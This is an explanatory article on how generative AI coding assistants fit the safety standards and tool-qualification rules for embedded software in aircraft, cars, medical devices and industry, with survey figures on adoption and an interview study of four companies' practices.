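# Generative AI coding assistants in safety-critical embedded software

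## What safety standards ask of embedded software and of the tools that write it

Embedded software runs inside a device whose main purpose is not computing, such as a car's brakes, an aircraft's flight controls, an infusion pump, or the controller that shuts a valve in a chemical plant. It runs on small processors with little memory and has to respond within fixed time limits. It is safety-critical when a fault in it can injure or kill. Companies develop safety-critical software under published standards, and they generally have to convince an assessor or a public authority that they have followed those standards.

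Coding assistants are tools built on large language models, which are statistical models trained on very large amounts of text and code. They write, change or explain code in response to requests in ordinary language. Some, known as agents, also run compilers and tests and work through a task in several steps. Sun and Staron (2026), in *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering*, describe why embedded teams find these tools awkward. The traditional process relies on fixed requirements, regulations and tools, and on stable, auditable steps that lead from them to the finished program. A language model adds a probabilistic step to this process, because its output can vary between runs and model versions.

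How seriously AI coding assistants conflict with safety standards depends on what the standards require to be predictable. The standards regulate the program, the evidence about it and, under certain conditions, the tools. They contain much less about how an author arrives at a line of code. Separate rules apply to neural networks that run inside the product, such as those in a camera system that recognises pedestrians.

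### The four main standards

IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety-related electronic and programmable systems, and makers of industrial controllers apply it directly. ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles, as explained in *Assessment of the ISO 26262 Standard* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2012), a review for the US Department of Transportation. Part 6 of ISO 26262 covers software and follows the "V model", in which each design step has a matching test step.

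DO-178C covers aircraft software. The American aviation standards body RTCA published it in December 2011, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, issues it as ED-12C. It is not law, but under *AMC 20-115D* (2017) the European aviation regulator, EASA, accepts it as one way to show compliance with the airworthiness rules. An applicant may propose another that ensures an equivalent level of software safety. DO-178C sets objectives and leaves the method open. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025) reports on an aerospace company that replaced its traditional step-by-step process with short iterative cycles and still met the objectives for the most critical grade of software. An objective-based standard therefore does not rule out coding assistants merely because they are a new way to write code.

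IEC 62304 covers the life cycle of medical device software. Railways and European space projects have their own standards. In *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development*, Bagnara (2021) considers ISO 26262's treatment of tools not very different from that of the other standards.

### Criticality levels

Each standard grades software by how serious a failure would be, and the grade determines how much work is required. *Are You Qualified For This Position?* (Cofer, 2015), a talk by an engineer at the avionics company Rockwell Collins, lists the five levels in DO-178C: A for catastrophic failures, B for hazardous failures with serious injuries, C for a significant reduction in safety margins, D for an annoyance to the crew, and E for no effect. Level A code must meet 71 objectives, and flight control computers are typically at this level.

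In ISO 26262, the grade is based on a hazard analysis. According to *ISO 26262*, a page by the tool vendor LDRA, engineers list the hazardous events that a system could cause and rate each one for exposure (how likely the situation is to arise), severity (how much harm it could do) and controllability (whether the driver can avoid the harm). These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A to D, with D for the highest risk. Where no safety requirement applies, the grade is QM, for "quality management". According to *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), the level is assigned first to a safety goal and then to every requirement derived from that goal. A small function in a braking controller can therefore carry ASIL D because of a safety goal set several documents higher up.

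IEC 61508 uses safety integrity levels from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the highest. IEC 62304 has three classes, from A, for software that cannot cause injury, to C, for software that could cause death or serious injury. The letter A marks the most demanding grade in aircraft (Level A) but the least demanding of the four in cars (ASIL A).

A higher grade tightens the rules on the code itself. In the ISO 26262 tables that Bagnara reproduces, avoiding recursion (functions that call themselves, which makes memory use hard to bound) is "recommended" at ASIL A and B and "highly recommended" at C and D. Using a restricted language subset is "highly recommended" at every level. For C and C++, that subset is normally MISRA, a published set of restrictions on constructs that compilers may interpret differently or that programmers often get wrong.

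### Three properties called determinism

Engineers use "determinism" for at least three different properties, and discussions of AI in embedded work easily confuse them. Sun and Staron do this when they contrast the strict determinism of embedded products with the varying outputs of language models, which compares a property of the product with a property of the process that wrote it.

Execution determinism means that the finished program gives the same outputs for the same inputs and internal state, within known time limits. The standards require this mostly through specific rules. EASA's guidance lists features that make execution unpredictable, including dynamic memory allocation, out-of-order execution and contention for shared resources, and recommends that developers address such sources of error during design. Under DO-178C, checking the source code includes analysing worst-case execution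 time and stack usage. ISO 26262 highly recommends appropriate scheduling properties at every ASIL.

Build reproducibility means that the same source and the same toolchain yield the same binary, even years later. Standards require it through configuration management. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) lists archiving and retrieval, control of the development environment and an index of that environment's configuration among the contents of DO-178C. An aircraft may fly for decades, and someone will have to rebuild, retest and modify its software long after the original team has left. The toolchain matters as much as the source. Bagnara counts 112 points on which the C99 version of C leaves behaviour to the compiler, and warns that changing a single compiler option can have important consequences.

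Generation repeatability means that the same prompt, model and settings yield the same code. Language models lack this property by default, but none of the four standards requires it of whoever writes the code. Human programmers lack it too. An engineer who writes the same function twice, a month apart, will produce two different texts, and the assessor examines the archived one.

Tan (2026) argues in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* that, whether a generator is deterministic or random, accepting its output depends on things that generation does not supply: the requirement, a way to make that requirement checkable, a rule for accepting the result, and a plan for when the evidence falls short. Fixing a tool's versions, inputs and configuration makes its output repeatable, but Tan notes that "repeatability is not validation". Tan's demonstration is a structural analysis of a wing spar,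 in which an AI-written design program entered the workflow after passing 23 fixed checks, so it supports the argument for embedded software only by analogy.

Repeatable generation matters in one case, when a company wants an assessor to trust the generator so that the company can skip checks on the output. The rules on tools govern that case.

### Reliability and traceability

Hardware reliability is expressed as a rate, such as failures per million hours. ISO 26262 distinguishes random failures, which come from the ageing of hardware, from systematic failures, which come from errors in design or production and typically recur under the same conditions, as a talk at the 2025 developers' meeting of the compiler project LLVM explains. Software does not wear out, so all its failures are systematic.

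The standards therefore put less weight on a measured failure rate than on integrity, which the automotive guideline *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2016) defines as the degree of trust one can have that software will provide its stated functions and properties under specified conditions. According to the guideline, published by the German electrical manufacturers' association ZVEI, developers can achieve integrity by keeping errors out of the software or by adding mechanisms that detect and control a malfunction while the system runs, such as a watchdog timer that trips when a task misses its deadline. The guideline acknowledges that development to an ASIL does not make software free of errors. DO-178C mentions statistical reliability models, but under "alternative methods". So a claim that an assistant writes correct functions nine times out of ten, even if true, is not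 the kind of evidence the standards use for any particular function.

Traceability means documented, two-way links between requirements, design, code and tests. In DO-178C, the chain runs from system requirements to high-level software requirements, then to low-level requirements and the software architecture, then to source code and finally executable object code, with verification at every link.

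In the flight guidance system that Cofer uses as an example, one requirement is that exactly one mode may be active. The design meets it with a state machine, a diagram of states and permitted transitions. On entering heading mode, the machine marks heading as active and sends a "deactivate" signal to the roll, navigation, approach and go-around modes. In the code, a C function sets one flag and causes the others to be cleared. The project's trace data link that function to the design element, and the design element to the requirement. Tests come from the requirement, not from the code. One test selects heading while navigation is active and checks that only heading remains active. A robustness test uses abnormal input, such as two mode switches pressed in the same cycle.

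Every piece of code must also link back up to a requirement that justifies it. Cofer sums up DO-178C as a demonstration that software implements its requirements "and nothing else (no surprises)". If a coding assistant adds an extra branch because similar programs usually have one, the team has to delete it or write a requirement for it, even if the branch looks sensible.

### How a language model's output differs from a compiler's

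A language model writes code one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a symbol. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary from the text so far, including the request and any files supplied with it. The probability of token i is then exp(z_i / T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j / T) over all tokens j, where z_i is the score of token i and T is a setting called the temperature. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

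Suppose a valve must close when the pressure reaches 8 bar, and the model has written "if (pressure". Suppose also that the only likely next tokens are ">" with a score of 2, ">=" with a score of 1 and "<" with a score of 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 67, 24 and 9 per cent. At 0.5, they are 87, 12 and a little under 2 per cent. As the temperature approaches zero, the software always picks the top-scoring token, though experiments on repeated prompts have found that some variation can remain. The valve has to close at exactly 8 bar, so the correct operator is ">=", and lowering the temperature makes the model choose the wrong one more consistently.

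Compilers and AI coding assistants both turn one text into another, but no document defines the correct output for an English prompt the way the ISO standard for C defines what source code means. A compiler tester can derive requirements from the standard, write tests for each one and trace the results back. According to Bagnara, a proper test suite has tens of thousands of tests for a compiler and thousands for a MISRA checker.

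Compilers still have bugs. According to the LLVM talk, some are hard to detect by testing the output alone, and coding guidelines do not protect against them. Bagnara shows one reason with a short function. A single test exercises every part of the C source, but after aggressive compiler optimisation the same test leaves some of the machine code unexecuted. He estimates that unit tests with full source coverage, by the strict measure that applies to critical software, reach only 50 to 80 per cent coverage of the assembly code.

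Model-based generators fall between compilers and language models. Engineers draw control logic as diagrams in an environment such as Simulink or SCADE, and the generator translates the diagrams into C. These generators also have bugs. *Bit-Precise Conformance Testing of Simulink Model Checkers* (2026) cites work that compared several code generation processes and found 11 new bugs in Simulink's code generation.

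The generator in SCADE is the usual example of a code generator that aircraft suppliers can qualify, meaning that they can present documented evidence that it is fit to rely on. According to *DO-330/ED-215* (Pothon, 2013), a guide to the aviation rules for tools, the tool's requirements define every rule for translating input into source code. Reviewers check that the rules are correct, and tests check that the tool implements them. This evidence gives confidence that "what is in the model is in the code", but not that the model is right. The supplier may then skip most of the usual source code review, including checks against the low-level requirements and coding standards, but must still analyze execution time and stack usage each time code is generated.

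Cofer was less impressed two years later, telling an audience that a qualified compiler or code generator "does not buy you much". Pothon's own account partly supports this view, since qualifying a generator takes about as much effort as the airborne software itself.

A conventional code generator's written translation rules therefore distinguish it from a language model more than its repeatable output does. Because it follows these rules, testing one input gives evidence about other inputs of the same class, and developers can list the constructs that trigger a known bug and avoid them. A language model has billions of numerical parameters instead of written rules, and no such list of constructs. A fixed random seed and a temperature of zero might make its output repeatable, but a reviewer still could not trace a given line to a rule or tell whether a slightly different prompt would trigger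 the same fault.

### When an aviation tool needs qualification

DO-178C requires a tool to be qualified only when it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that the standard requires and does so "without its output being verified", in the wording of *FTP 1055 Rev 3*, a document on tool qualification. The tool can stay unqualified if nobody uses it to show compliance with an objective, or if somebody verifies its output.

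When a tool is qualified, the certification authority accepts its work as evidence, and the applicant can omit or reduce a check. This is called certification credit, and it applies only within a particular project. Qualification is meant to give confidence "at least equivalent" to that of the processes the tool replaces, according to the standard, as quoted in LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*.

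Three criteria then determine how demanding the qualification is:

- Criterion 1 covers a tool whose output becomes part of the airborne software, so that the tool could insert an error.
- Criterion 2 covers a tool that automates verification and could fail to detect an error, where the applicant also uses its output to justify eliminating or reducing some other verification process, or a development process that could affect the airborne software.
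- Criterion 3 covers a tool that, within its intended use, could fail to detect an error.

The same tool can fall under criterion 2 or criterion 3, depending on what the applicant claims. Ibrahim and Durak (2021), in *State of the Art in Software Tool Qualification with DO-330*, give the example of a tool that proves properties of source code. Criterion 3 applies if the applicant uses the tool only to automate verification of that code, but criterion 2 applies if the applicant also argues that the proof makes a separate check for some class of error unnecessary. Pothon explains that DO-178C relies on several successive filters to catch errors, and a criterion 2 claim removes one of them.

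The companion document DO-330 defines five tool qualification levels, TQL-1 being the most demanding. The level follows from the criterion and the software level.

| | Level A software | Level B software | Level C software | Level D software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

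The requirements increase unevenly between levels. At TQL-5, the user specifies what the tool must do in the project and uses test cases to show that it does. From TQL-4 up to TQL-1, the tool must meet what Cofer describes as essentially the same objectives as the safety-critical software itself. Ibrahim and Durak list what each level adds: the developer's own requirements for the tool at TQL-4, low-level requirements and statement coverage at TQL-3, verification of the tool's source code at TQL-2, and the strictest form of test coverage at TQL-1.

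A coding assistant whose unverified output went into Level A software would fall under criterion 1 and need TQL-1. That level requires low-level requirements for the tool, and it is hard to see how anyone could write them for a language model. Frequent updates would also be an obstacle. According to *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a program-verification tool of that name, developers following DO-330 should use the qualified version under configuration control, and each release that changes the tool's capabilities may need to be qualified again.

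Before language models arrived, engineers had found a way to use code generators that were hard to qualify. Cofer suggests leaving the generator unqualified and qualifying a separate tool that verifies its code, which lowers the required tool qualification level from TQL-1 to TQL-5. Ibrahim and Durak describe a team that did this with TargetLink, a commercial code generator that the team judged difficult to qualify. The team qualified two verification tools and applied them to TargetLink's output.

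### The rules for cars and for industry

Under ISO 26262, a tool's classification depends partly on whether its errors would be caught. A company first rates tool impact (TI). TI1 applies where there is an argument that a malfunction of the tool can neither introduce an error into safety-related software nor fail to detect one, and TI2 applies in all other cases. The company then rates tool error detection (TD), which is its confidence that it will prevent a malfunction or catch the resulting wrong output. TD1 means high confidence, TD2 medium, and TD3 low or unknown. The two ratings together determine the tool confidence level (TCL), and the consultancy Validas gives the mapping on its page *What Is Tool Classification?*

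| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

The tool confidence level (TCL) is the confidence the company needs to have in the tool, though many newcomers take it to mean the confidence the tool has earned. TCL1 requires no qualification. TCL3 requires the most, and the choice of methods depends on the ASIL. For TCL3 at ASIL C and D, Bagnara lists two methods that the standard highly recommends: validating the tool and developing it in accordance with a safety standard. The standard only "recommends" a record of successful use and an assessment of the maker's development process. Validation has to take place in the user's own environment, with the exact configuration used in production.

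Sources differ on whether a vendor can qualify a tool in advance. Ibrahim and Durak report that, at least for the lower safety levels, ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 accept tools already certified by a body such as the German inspection organisation TÜV SÜD. Bagnara dismisses talk of "certified tools" as marketing, arguing that qualification always concerns a specific use. These positions are closer than they sound, since ZVEI lets vendors supply analyses and test suites but leaves the user responsible for suitable use.

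IEC 61508 sorts tools by what they do. In Ibrahim and Durak's summary, T1 tools generate nothing that goes into the executable code, T2 tools support testing, and T3 tools generate output that enters the executable. T1 tools need no qualification, while T2 corresponds roughly to verification tools in aviation and T3 to development tools. A plain text editor is T1, but a coding assistant that inserts functions into the source file from within the same editor is, on this reading, T3.

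### A coding assistant classified under ISO 26262

Suppose a supplier is writing ASIL D software for a brake controller, and an engineer asks a coding assistant for a C function that checks whether speed readings are plausible. The function must reject a reading of 0 km/h that arrives 20 milliseconds after one of 100 km/h, which is ZVEI's example of such a check. The danger is that the function compiles and looks reasonable but accepts the 0 km/h reading.

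Such an error would enter safety-related software, so the tool impact is TI2. Later checks do not change that rating, and the tool confidence level now depends on error detection.

In the first version of the case, the team independently verifies everything the assistant produces. A second engineer reviews the function against its requirement. A static analyser, which examines code without running it, checks the MISRA rules. Tests written from the requirement reach the coverage that ASIL D calls for. For an ordinary C-code generator, ZVEI assigns TD1 to this same combination of tests, reviews and static analysis. TI2 with TD1 gives TCL1, so the supplier does not have to qualify the assistant. ZVEI was writing in 2016 about conventional generators, so applying its reasoning to a language model is an inference. The inference is fair because the TD rating concerns the chance of catching a wrong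 output, however it was produced.

In the second version, the engineer reads the function, finds it convincing and merges it, and nobody tests it systematically afterwards. Confidence in detecting an error is now low or unknown, which means TD3. The tool confidence level rises from TCL1 to TCL3, although the assistant, the prompt and the code are the same. The supplier would have to qualify the assistant for ASIL D, but it could hardly show that the vendor developed a commercial language model in accordance with a safety standard. A validation of the exact configuration in use would lapse when the vendor replaced the model. The realistic course is the other one that ZVEI offers, adding checks until the detection rating improves.

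ZVEI also allows TD1 where a company runs two different generators and compares the results, because both are unlikely to fail in the same way. Tan cites research on more than 350 language models that found substantially correlated errors, even between models from different providers. Agreement between two assistants is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between two conventional generators.

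The tools that check the code also need to be classified. In ZVEI's examples, a static analyser that misses errors of a kind no other test looks for is rated TI2 and TD3, which makes it TCL3, so it needs qualification. A rating holds only for the process the company described. ZVEI warns that changing the process, for example by removing a redundant tool, can invalidate the argument for a given confidence level. If the brake supplier later lets the assistant write the tests as well as the function, a single misreading of the requirement can affect both, and the supplier has to make the case for TD1 again.

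## How widely embedded developers use coding assistants: surveys and company statements

Under ISO 26262, the brake supplier in the example above did not have to qualify its coding assistant because the team checked everything the assistant wrote. A supplier can make that argument only about tools it knows its engineers are using. According to surveys from 2025, 80 to 90 per cent of embedded teams use AI tools, and some engineers use them without their employer's permission.

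### Black Duck's survey

The most detailed figures on company policy come from Black Duck (2025), an American company that sells tools for testing code and tracking open-source components. The polling firm Censuswide surveyed 785 development and security professionals for Black Duck in June 2025. The respondents worked in eight countries (Apostol, 2025, *Embedded Software Faces Critical AI Governance Risks, 2025 Report Finds*). AI coding assistants were already in use at 89.3 per cent of their organisations. Corey Hamilton, the principal researcher, called the figure "a little bit surprising" in an interview published by Black Duck, because people generally regard embedded software as a cautious field.

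In 39 per cent of these organisations, only certain developers may use an assistant. Another quarter ban assistants altogether, and three quarters of that group admit that developers use them anyway, a practice known as "shadow AI".

Of the respondents, 21.1 per cent were not confident that they could prevent AI from introducing security vulnerabilities, and 18 per cent were not confident that they could manage the risk from open-source licences. Models learn from public code and can reproduce fragments whose licence obliges a company to credit the author or even publish its own source. Both results are opinions about a company's own checks, and a company with weak checks may be as confident as one with strong checks.

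### How the 89 per cent and the bans fit together

If 25 per cent of organisations prohibit coding assistants, at most 75 per cent permit them, so 89 per cent cannot all be using them with permission. At least 14 of those 89 percentage points must come from organisations whose developers break the rules. The true number is probably higher, since Black Duck also reports that 18 per cent of companies know of developers using AI tools against policy. That is close to three quarters of a quarter. (Hamilton put the share at "about 70%" in the interview, which fits equally well after rounding.)

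If the 89 per cent includes all the known unauthorised use, the organisations divide roughly as follows.

| Policy and practice | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Any developer may use assistants | about 32% (by subtraction) |
| Only certain developers may use them | 39% |
| Prohibited, but developers use them | 18% |
| Prohibited, with no known use | about 7% (by subtraction) |
| No ban, but no use, or answer unclear | about 4% (by subtraction) |

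The subtraction assumes that the categories do not overlap and that every organisation with restricted access uses assistants. Under those assumptions, about 71 per cent of organisations use assistants with permission, and fewer than half of those give every developer access.

Unauthorised use may well be more common than 18 per cent, because respondents can report only what they know about. Their answers probably also depend on their position in the company. In the same survey, 86 per cent of chief technology officers and directors considered their projects successful, compared with 56 per cent of hands-on developers. The two groups may also disagree about which tools their colleagues use.

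In safety-critical work, unauthorised use mainly weakens the argument about tools. Suppose an engineer at the brake supplier pastes a function from a private chatbot account into the ASIL D source code. If the second engineer's review, the static analysis and the testing are done properly, the function will get the same checks as handwritten code. But the supplier has never classified the chatbot and has no generation record (the stored prompt, model version, settings and reviewer) for the function. The supplier also cannot tell whether the colleague who wrote the tests used the same model and repeated the same misreading of the requirement. A ban that engineers ignore can therefore leave a company knowing less about how its code was produced than if it had permitted assistants under conditions.

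Confidentiality is one likely reason for the bans, since many assistants send source code to an outside provider. *Survey of GenAI for Automotive Software Development* (2025), a review of about 60 publicly available works, reports that the car industry prefers models it can run locally when it needs to protect intellectual property. Engineers whose company offers such a model have one less reason to use a banned assistant.

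### What the surveys count as "use"

RunSafe Security (2025), which sells protection for embedded software, surveyed more than 200 people who work on embedded systems in critical infrastructure. Perforce (2026), a vendor of development tools, surveyed the car industry together with Automotive IQ and the Eclipse Foundation. For comparison, two other surveys cover software developers in general. Giray, Demirörs and colleagues (2025) collected answers from 38 countries between May and November 2025 for their academic paper, *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering*. Sonar, which sells code analysis tools, published the *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026).

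| Survey | Respondents | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Duck | 785 embedded development and security professionals | Organisations using AI coding assistants | 89.3% |
| RunSafe Security | Over 200 embedded professionals in the US, UK and Germany | Respondents using AI tools in embedded development | 80.5% |
| RunSafe Security | The same | Respondents who have deployed AI-generated code to production systems | 83.5% |
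| Perforce | About 450 automotive professionals | Respondents using AI in product design | 71% |
| Giray and colleagues | 204 software practitioners | Practitioners regularly using generative AI | 80% |
| Sonar | Software developers in general | Developers using AI on "mission-critical services" | 58% |

None of these figures measures how many companies ship AI-written code in a safety function. Black Duck's survey counts an organisation as a user if it uses assistants at all, so a company where one engineer asks a chatbot to explain an error message might count the same as one where every developer generates code all day.

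RunSafe's production figure comes closest to answering the question. The company says AI-generated code already runs in medical devices, industrial control systems, vehicles and energy infrastructure. But Help Net Security's *From experiment to production, AI settles into embedded software development* notes that the 83 per cent covers deployment "either broadly or in limited cases", and that nearly half of respondents report AI-generated code in multiple systems. RunSafe's announcement does not break the figure down by criticality level. A respondent could truthfully answer yes if AI-generated code formatted an infusion pump's usage log but did not control the dose.

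RunSafe's figures also appear inconsistent, because more respondents have put AI-generated code into production (83.5 per cent) than currently use AI tools (80.5 per cent). Some may have stopped using the tools or received the code from a supplier. Others may have shipped AI-generated code while still describing themselves as "evaluating" AI, as about 20 per cent did. Help Net Security reports both that nobody avoids AI entirely and that a small fraction do not use it at all. The gap is only six or seven people out of a little over 200, so it may mean little, but it suggests that some respondents understood the questions differently.

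In RunSafe's survey, testing and validation was the most common use, at 28 per cent, followed by code generation at 19 per cent, with deployment automation and documentation close behind. These shares are low beside the headline figure of 83 per cent, which suggests that respondents chose one main use instead of all that applied. In aviation, an assistant that drafts tests would fall under the criteria for verification tools, which are less demanding than the criterion for tools that write airborne code.

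Perforce's figure of 71 per cent is a poor guide to the use of coding assistants, although its survey is the only one of these confined to the car industry. The survey drew 466 responses between September and December 2025, according to Perforce. Its announcement described the 71 per cent as the share using AI in product design, and added that 45 per cent also use AI as part of the end product. The chapter on AI in Perforce's *2026 State of Automotive Software Development Report* (2026) describes the same 71 per cent as "implementing AI in their vehicles", with 24 per cent saying AI drives the vehicle design and 47 per cent saying it affects some components. A team that buys a neural network for its parking camera and writes all its own C by hand could therefore count towards the 71 per cent. The 54 per cent who worried about safety were thinking mainly of decisions made by algorithms in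 autonomous vehicles.

### Embedded is wider than safety-critical

Black Duck's sample seems to lean towards less critical embedded software. The field includes printers and doorbell cameras as well as flight control computers, and of these only the last need Level A evidence. Python was the most widely used language among respondents, at 27 per cent, just ahead of C++ at 26 per cent, and 21 per cent used JavaScript. Python normally allocates memory while the program runs, which EASA lists as a threat to predictable execution, so it is an unlikely choice for a brake controller. The survey also found that 96.1 per cent of the organisations were building open-source AI models into their products. Such models seem more likely in cameras and gateways than in a small processor that closes a valve.

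In Perforce's survey of the car industry, 82 per cent of respondents used at least one coding standard, and 61 per cent named MISRA as their top standard. ISO 26262 highly recommends a restricted language subset at every ASIL, so the 18 per cent who used no standard probably write entertainment systems, phone apps or other software with no safety requirement.

Developers in Sonar's survey reported using AI for prototypes (88 per cent), for internal, non-critical production software (83 per cent), for customer-facing applications (73 per cent) and for mission-critical services (58 per cent). A mission-critical service may be a payment system whose failure costs money but injures nobody, so the last figure cannot be applied to safety-critical software such as brake control. But use fell as the work became more critical, and if the same is true among embedded developers, an average over all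 embedded software will overstate use in safety functions.

Qt's *The State of Software Quality in Safety-Critical Industries* (2026) covers a narrower group: 100 engineering and product leaders in the automotive, medical technology, industrial automation and aerospace sectors. It concerns technical debt, the accumulated problems caused by shortcuts in code, and does not measure the use of assistants. It does describe the checks that a company using an unqualified assistant would depend on. Only 38 per cent of these leaders relied on commercial tools to maintain and verify software quality. Many checks were manual or inconsistent for 24 per cent, while 11 per cent relied entirely on manual reviews and home-made scripts, and 4 per cent had no structured approach. More than a third wanted their tools to enforce MISRA and similar rules better. A company with weaker checks would struggle to claim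 high confidence that it would catch an assistant's errors.

Qt sponsored that survey and sells development tools, so its results call for caution, as do those from Black Duck, RunSafe, Perforce and Sonar. Their announcements tend to report a worrying percentage and then point to the type of product that would address it. RunSafe, for example, sells runtime protection and reports that most respondents rate runtime protection for AI-generated code as "highly important". Sponsors probably have the most influence over which risks the questions cover. The reported overall level of use is more credible, because Giray and colleagues, who are university researchers, found almost the same figure for software in general as RunSafe did for embedded work. However, people who already use AI may be more willing to answer a survey about it, which would raise the academic figure too.

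Black Duck has also reported 97 per cent adoption in a newer survey of more than 800 enterprise software engineers and operations staff, according to Digital IT News' *Black Duck State of AI-Powered Software Development Report Released*. This figure does not necessarily update the earlier ones for embedded developers.

### What manufacturers and suppliers have disclosed

Company statements are more specific about tasks than surveys are, but they cover few firms. Airbus signed an agreement with the French model developer Mistral AI in May 2026. An Airbus specialist then named documentation and pilot assistance as the first applications, according to Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance*. In November the company extended the cooperation to cybersecurity, as La Lettre's *Airbus décline son accord avec Mistral AI dans la cybersécurité* (2026) reported.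 The reported uses do not include writing flight control code.

Siemens, which makes industrial controllers among other products, has gone further with code generation, but in web, cloud and desktop software. *Empirical Insights from AI-Powered Software Engineering in Practice* (Mersch, Johns and colleagues, 2026) describes a field study in which 500 Siemens volunteers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on about 20 industrial software projects from November 2025 to March 2026. Code generation was the most common use, at 90 per cent, and 57 per cent generated test cases or test data. Satisfaction reached 91.6 per cent, but only 50.9 per cent of the feedback expressed high or very high trust in the agent's output.

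The six rounds of questionnaires at Siemens drew 405 responses in total, or about 68 per round from 500 participants, roughly one in seven. Volunteers who disliked the tool may have stopped answering, so the satisfaction figure is probably too high. Such dropout is less likely to explain the lower figure for trust, since it comes from the same well-disposed group.

Accounts from embedded teams are more tentative. The ten senior experts whom Sun and Staron interviewed at four companies were still evaluating generative tools. *Survey of GenAI for Automotive Software Development* described the car industry in July 2025 as beginning to adopt them, chiefly for code generation. Black Duck's respondents had reported 89 per cent use a month earlier. Both can be true if many engineers had an assistant but few companies had officially included one in their development process.

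AI4SDV, a European project with more than 50 partners from industry and research, aims to build such a process for cars. The partners are developing an open, AI-assisted toolchain for "software-defined vehicles", whose functions depend mainly on software. According to Fraunhofer IESE (2026), the German research institute responsible for safety engineering in the project, the planned uses include generating code and tests and finding errors in system architectures. The partners expect AI to support up to 80 per cent of engineering tasks in the long term, and they want more than 30 per cent fewer errors in the first complete versions of functions. These figures are targets, and "support" could mean anything from looking up a clause in a standard to writing a controller.

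A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Jan Reich, who heads the safety engineering department at Fraunhofer IESE, argues that faster coding helps a company little if the safety case is finished months after the software. The institute is therefore studying how AI could extract safety knowledge from standards, analyse the effects of a change and link safety cases across documents, with engineers reviewing the results.

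The automotive supplier AUMOVIO tried a coding assistant in a two-week pilot with nine developers, described in *Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Amazon Web Services and AUMOVIO. The developers were volunteers on active C and C++ projects and used the assistant on their own production tasks. It could generate code, edit code, and verify code against a set of automotive rules. Its source material included safety-related work, and one example in its training data is a function labelled ASIL D that validates engine parameters.

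Four of the nine developers used the assistant daily and four used it rarely. Verification received four of the ten votes for most-used function, and generating and editing received three each. Developers also used verification on code that people had written. With so few votes, the ranking is weak evidence, but it agrees with RunSafe's finding that testing comes ahead of code generation. One developer said the output always conformed to the rules, and five said it did most of the time. The survey answers are the only usage data. Zinovyeva and colleagues did not record whether developers committed any generated code to the product, or how much they changed it first.

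## Ten engineers at four companies: practices and obstacles

In a study published in January 2026, Sun and Staron spoke to ten senior experts at four companies to learn how embedded teams are reorganising their work around generative AI coding assistants, and what gets in the way. The companies were a medium-sized communications company, a large electronics company, an energy control company with fewer than 1,000 employees, and a large machinery manufacturer. None is listed as a maker of cars, aircraft or medical devices, although engineers at the electronics company talked about automotive requirements.

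The researchers chose people who were already working on their employer's AI initiatives. In focus groups, each company presented its projects, and the participants then discussed how they used the tools and what worried them. The same ten people later brainstormed using Mentimeter, a live polling tool. They typed answers to open questions, such as when a human check could be skipped, and answered others by dividing 100 points among options, such as which technology would matter most. Two researchers then used thematic analysis, sorting the transcribed statements into recurring topics, and identified eleven practices and fourteen obstacles. The paper prints the polling questions but not the scores, so its findings rest on the participants' statements.

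Interviews can show that a practice exists, but not how common it is or whether it works. The four companies were still evaluating the tools, and people who run AI projects have some interest in seeing those projects succeed. Much of the evidence also comes from the electronics company, whose engineers the paper quotes in support of nine of the eleven practices. The paper's summary of obstacles supports each of the fourteen with statements from a single company.

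### What the engineers do differently

One ordinary job, writing a driver for a new pressure sensor, illustrates most of the practices. A driver is the code a program uses to operate a piece of hardware.

The work starts with an instruction file, often called agent.md, which the team keeps next to the source code. It describes the code's purpose, timing limits and hardware requirements for the model. For example, it might specify that the program must read the sensor every 10 milliseconds and that another device shares the same connection. Either fact would be hard to infer from the existing C code. Participants also spoke of "AI-friendly code", which an engineer at the machinery company described as "more structured comments and clear logic". Some saw this as a stopgap until models improve, and others as good practice that will last. The second view seems more convincing for embedded work,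 because the same comments will help whoever maintains the code in ten years.

The engineer then takes a prompt from a shared repository instead of writing a new one. At the energy control company, all developers use the same instructions so that the code has a consistent style. Version control shows who changed a prompt and when, as it does for source code.

Next, the agent compiles its draft, reads the error messages and revises the code. It may also run a simulator or tests. An engineer at the electronics company said that a model with access to the compiler "becomes much better", though Sun and Staron did not measure the improvement. This feedback loop does not catch every error. For example, a compiler will flag an undeclared variable but not a driver that reads the wrong sensor.

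In *Agentic AI in Industry*, Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies, some of them subject to safety regulation. One company used an agent to find scattered product knowledge but avoided generating embedded code, because reviewing the code and debugging it with the compiler remained too difficult.

Agents also write tests for the driver. The communications company uses them "a lot" to generate test cases, and the energy control company has built custom agents for unit tests, which check one function at a time. The electronics company said it was "moving towards" a pipeline with separate agents for writing, compiling, testing and deploying the code. No other company described such a pipeline.

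An engineer still has to check the generated code. The machinery company's engineer said a developer "cannot just take the code, needs to rewrite it", which suggests the tool there saves some typing but little thinking. Several companies also require internal approval before generated code goes into a product. A compliance team or a designated "AI champion" reviews licences and other legal questions.

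Finally, Sun and Staron count storing the prompt, model version and settings with the code among the practices, but their evidence is mixed. One participant's team had begun saving every prompt used for production code. The energy control company kept its instruction files in GitLab, a version control system, but an engineer there said of storing prompts and model identifiers that "there's no process for that yet". Sun and Staron also list the missing process among the fourteen obstacles, so some of these teams had yet to adopt the practice.

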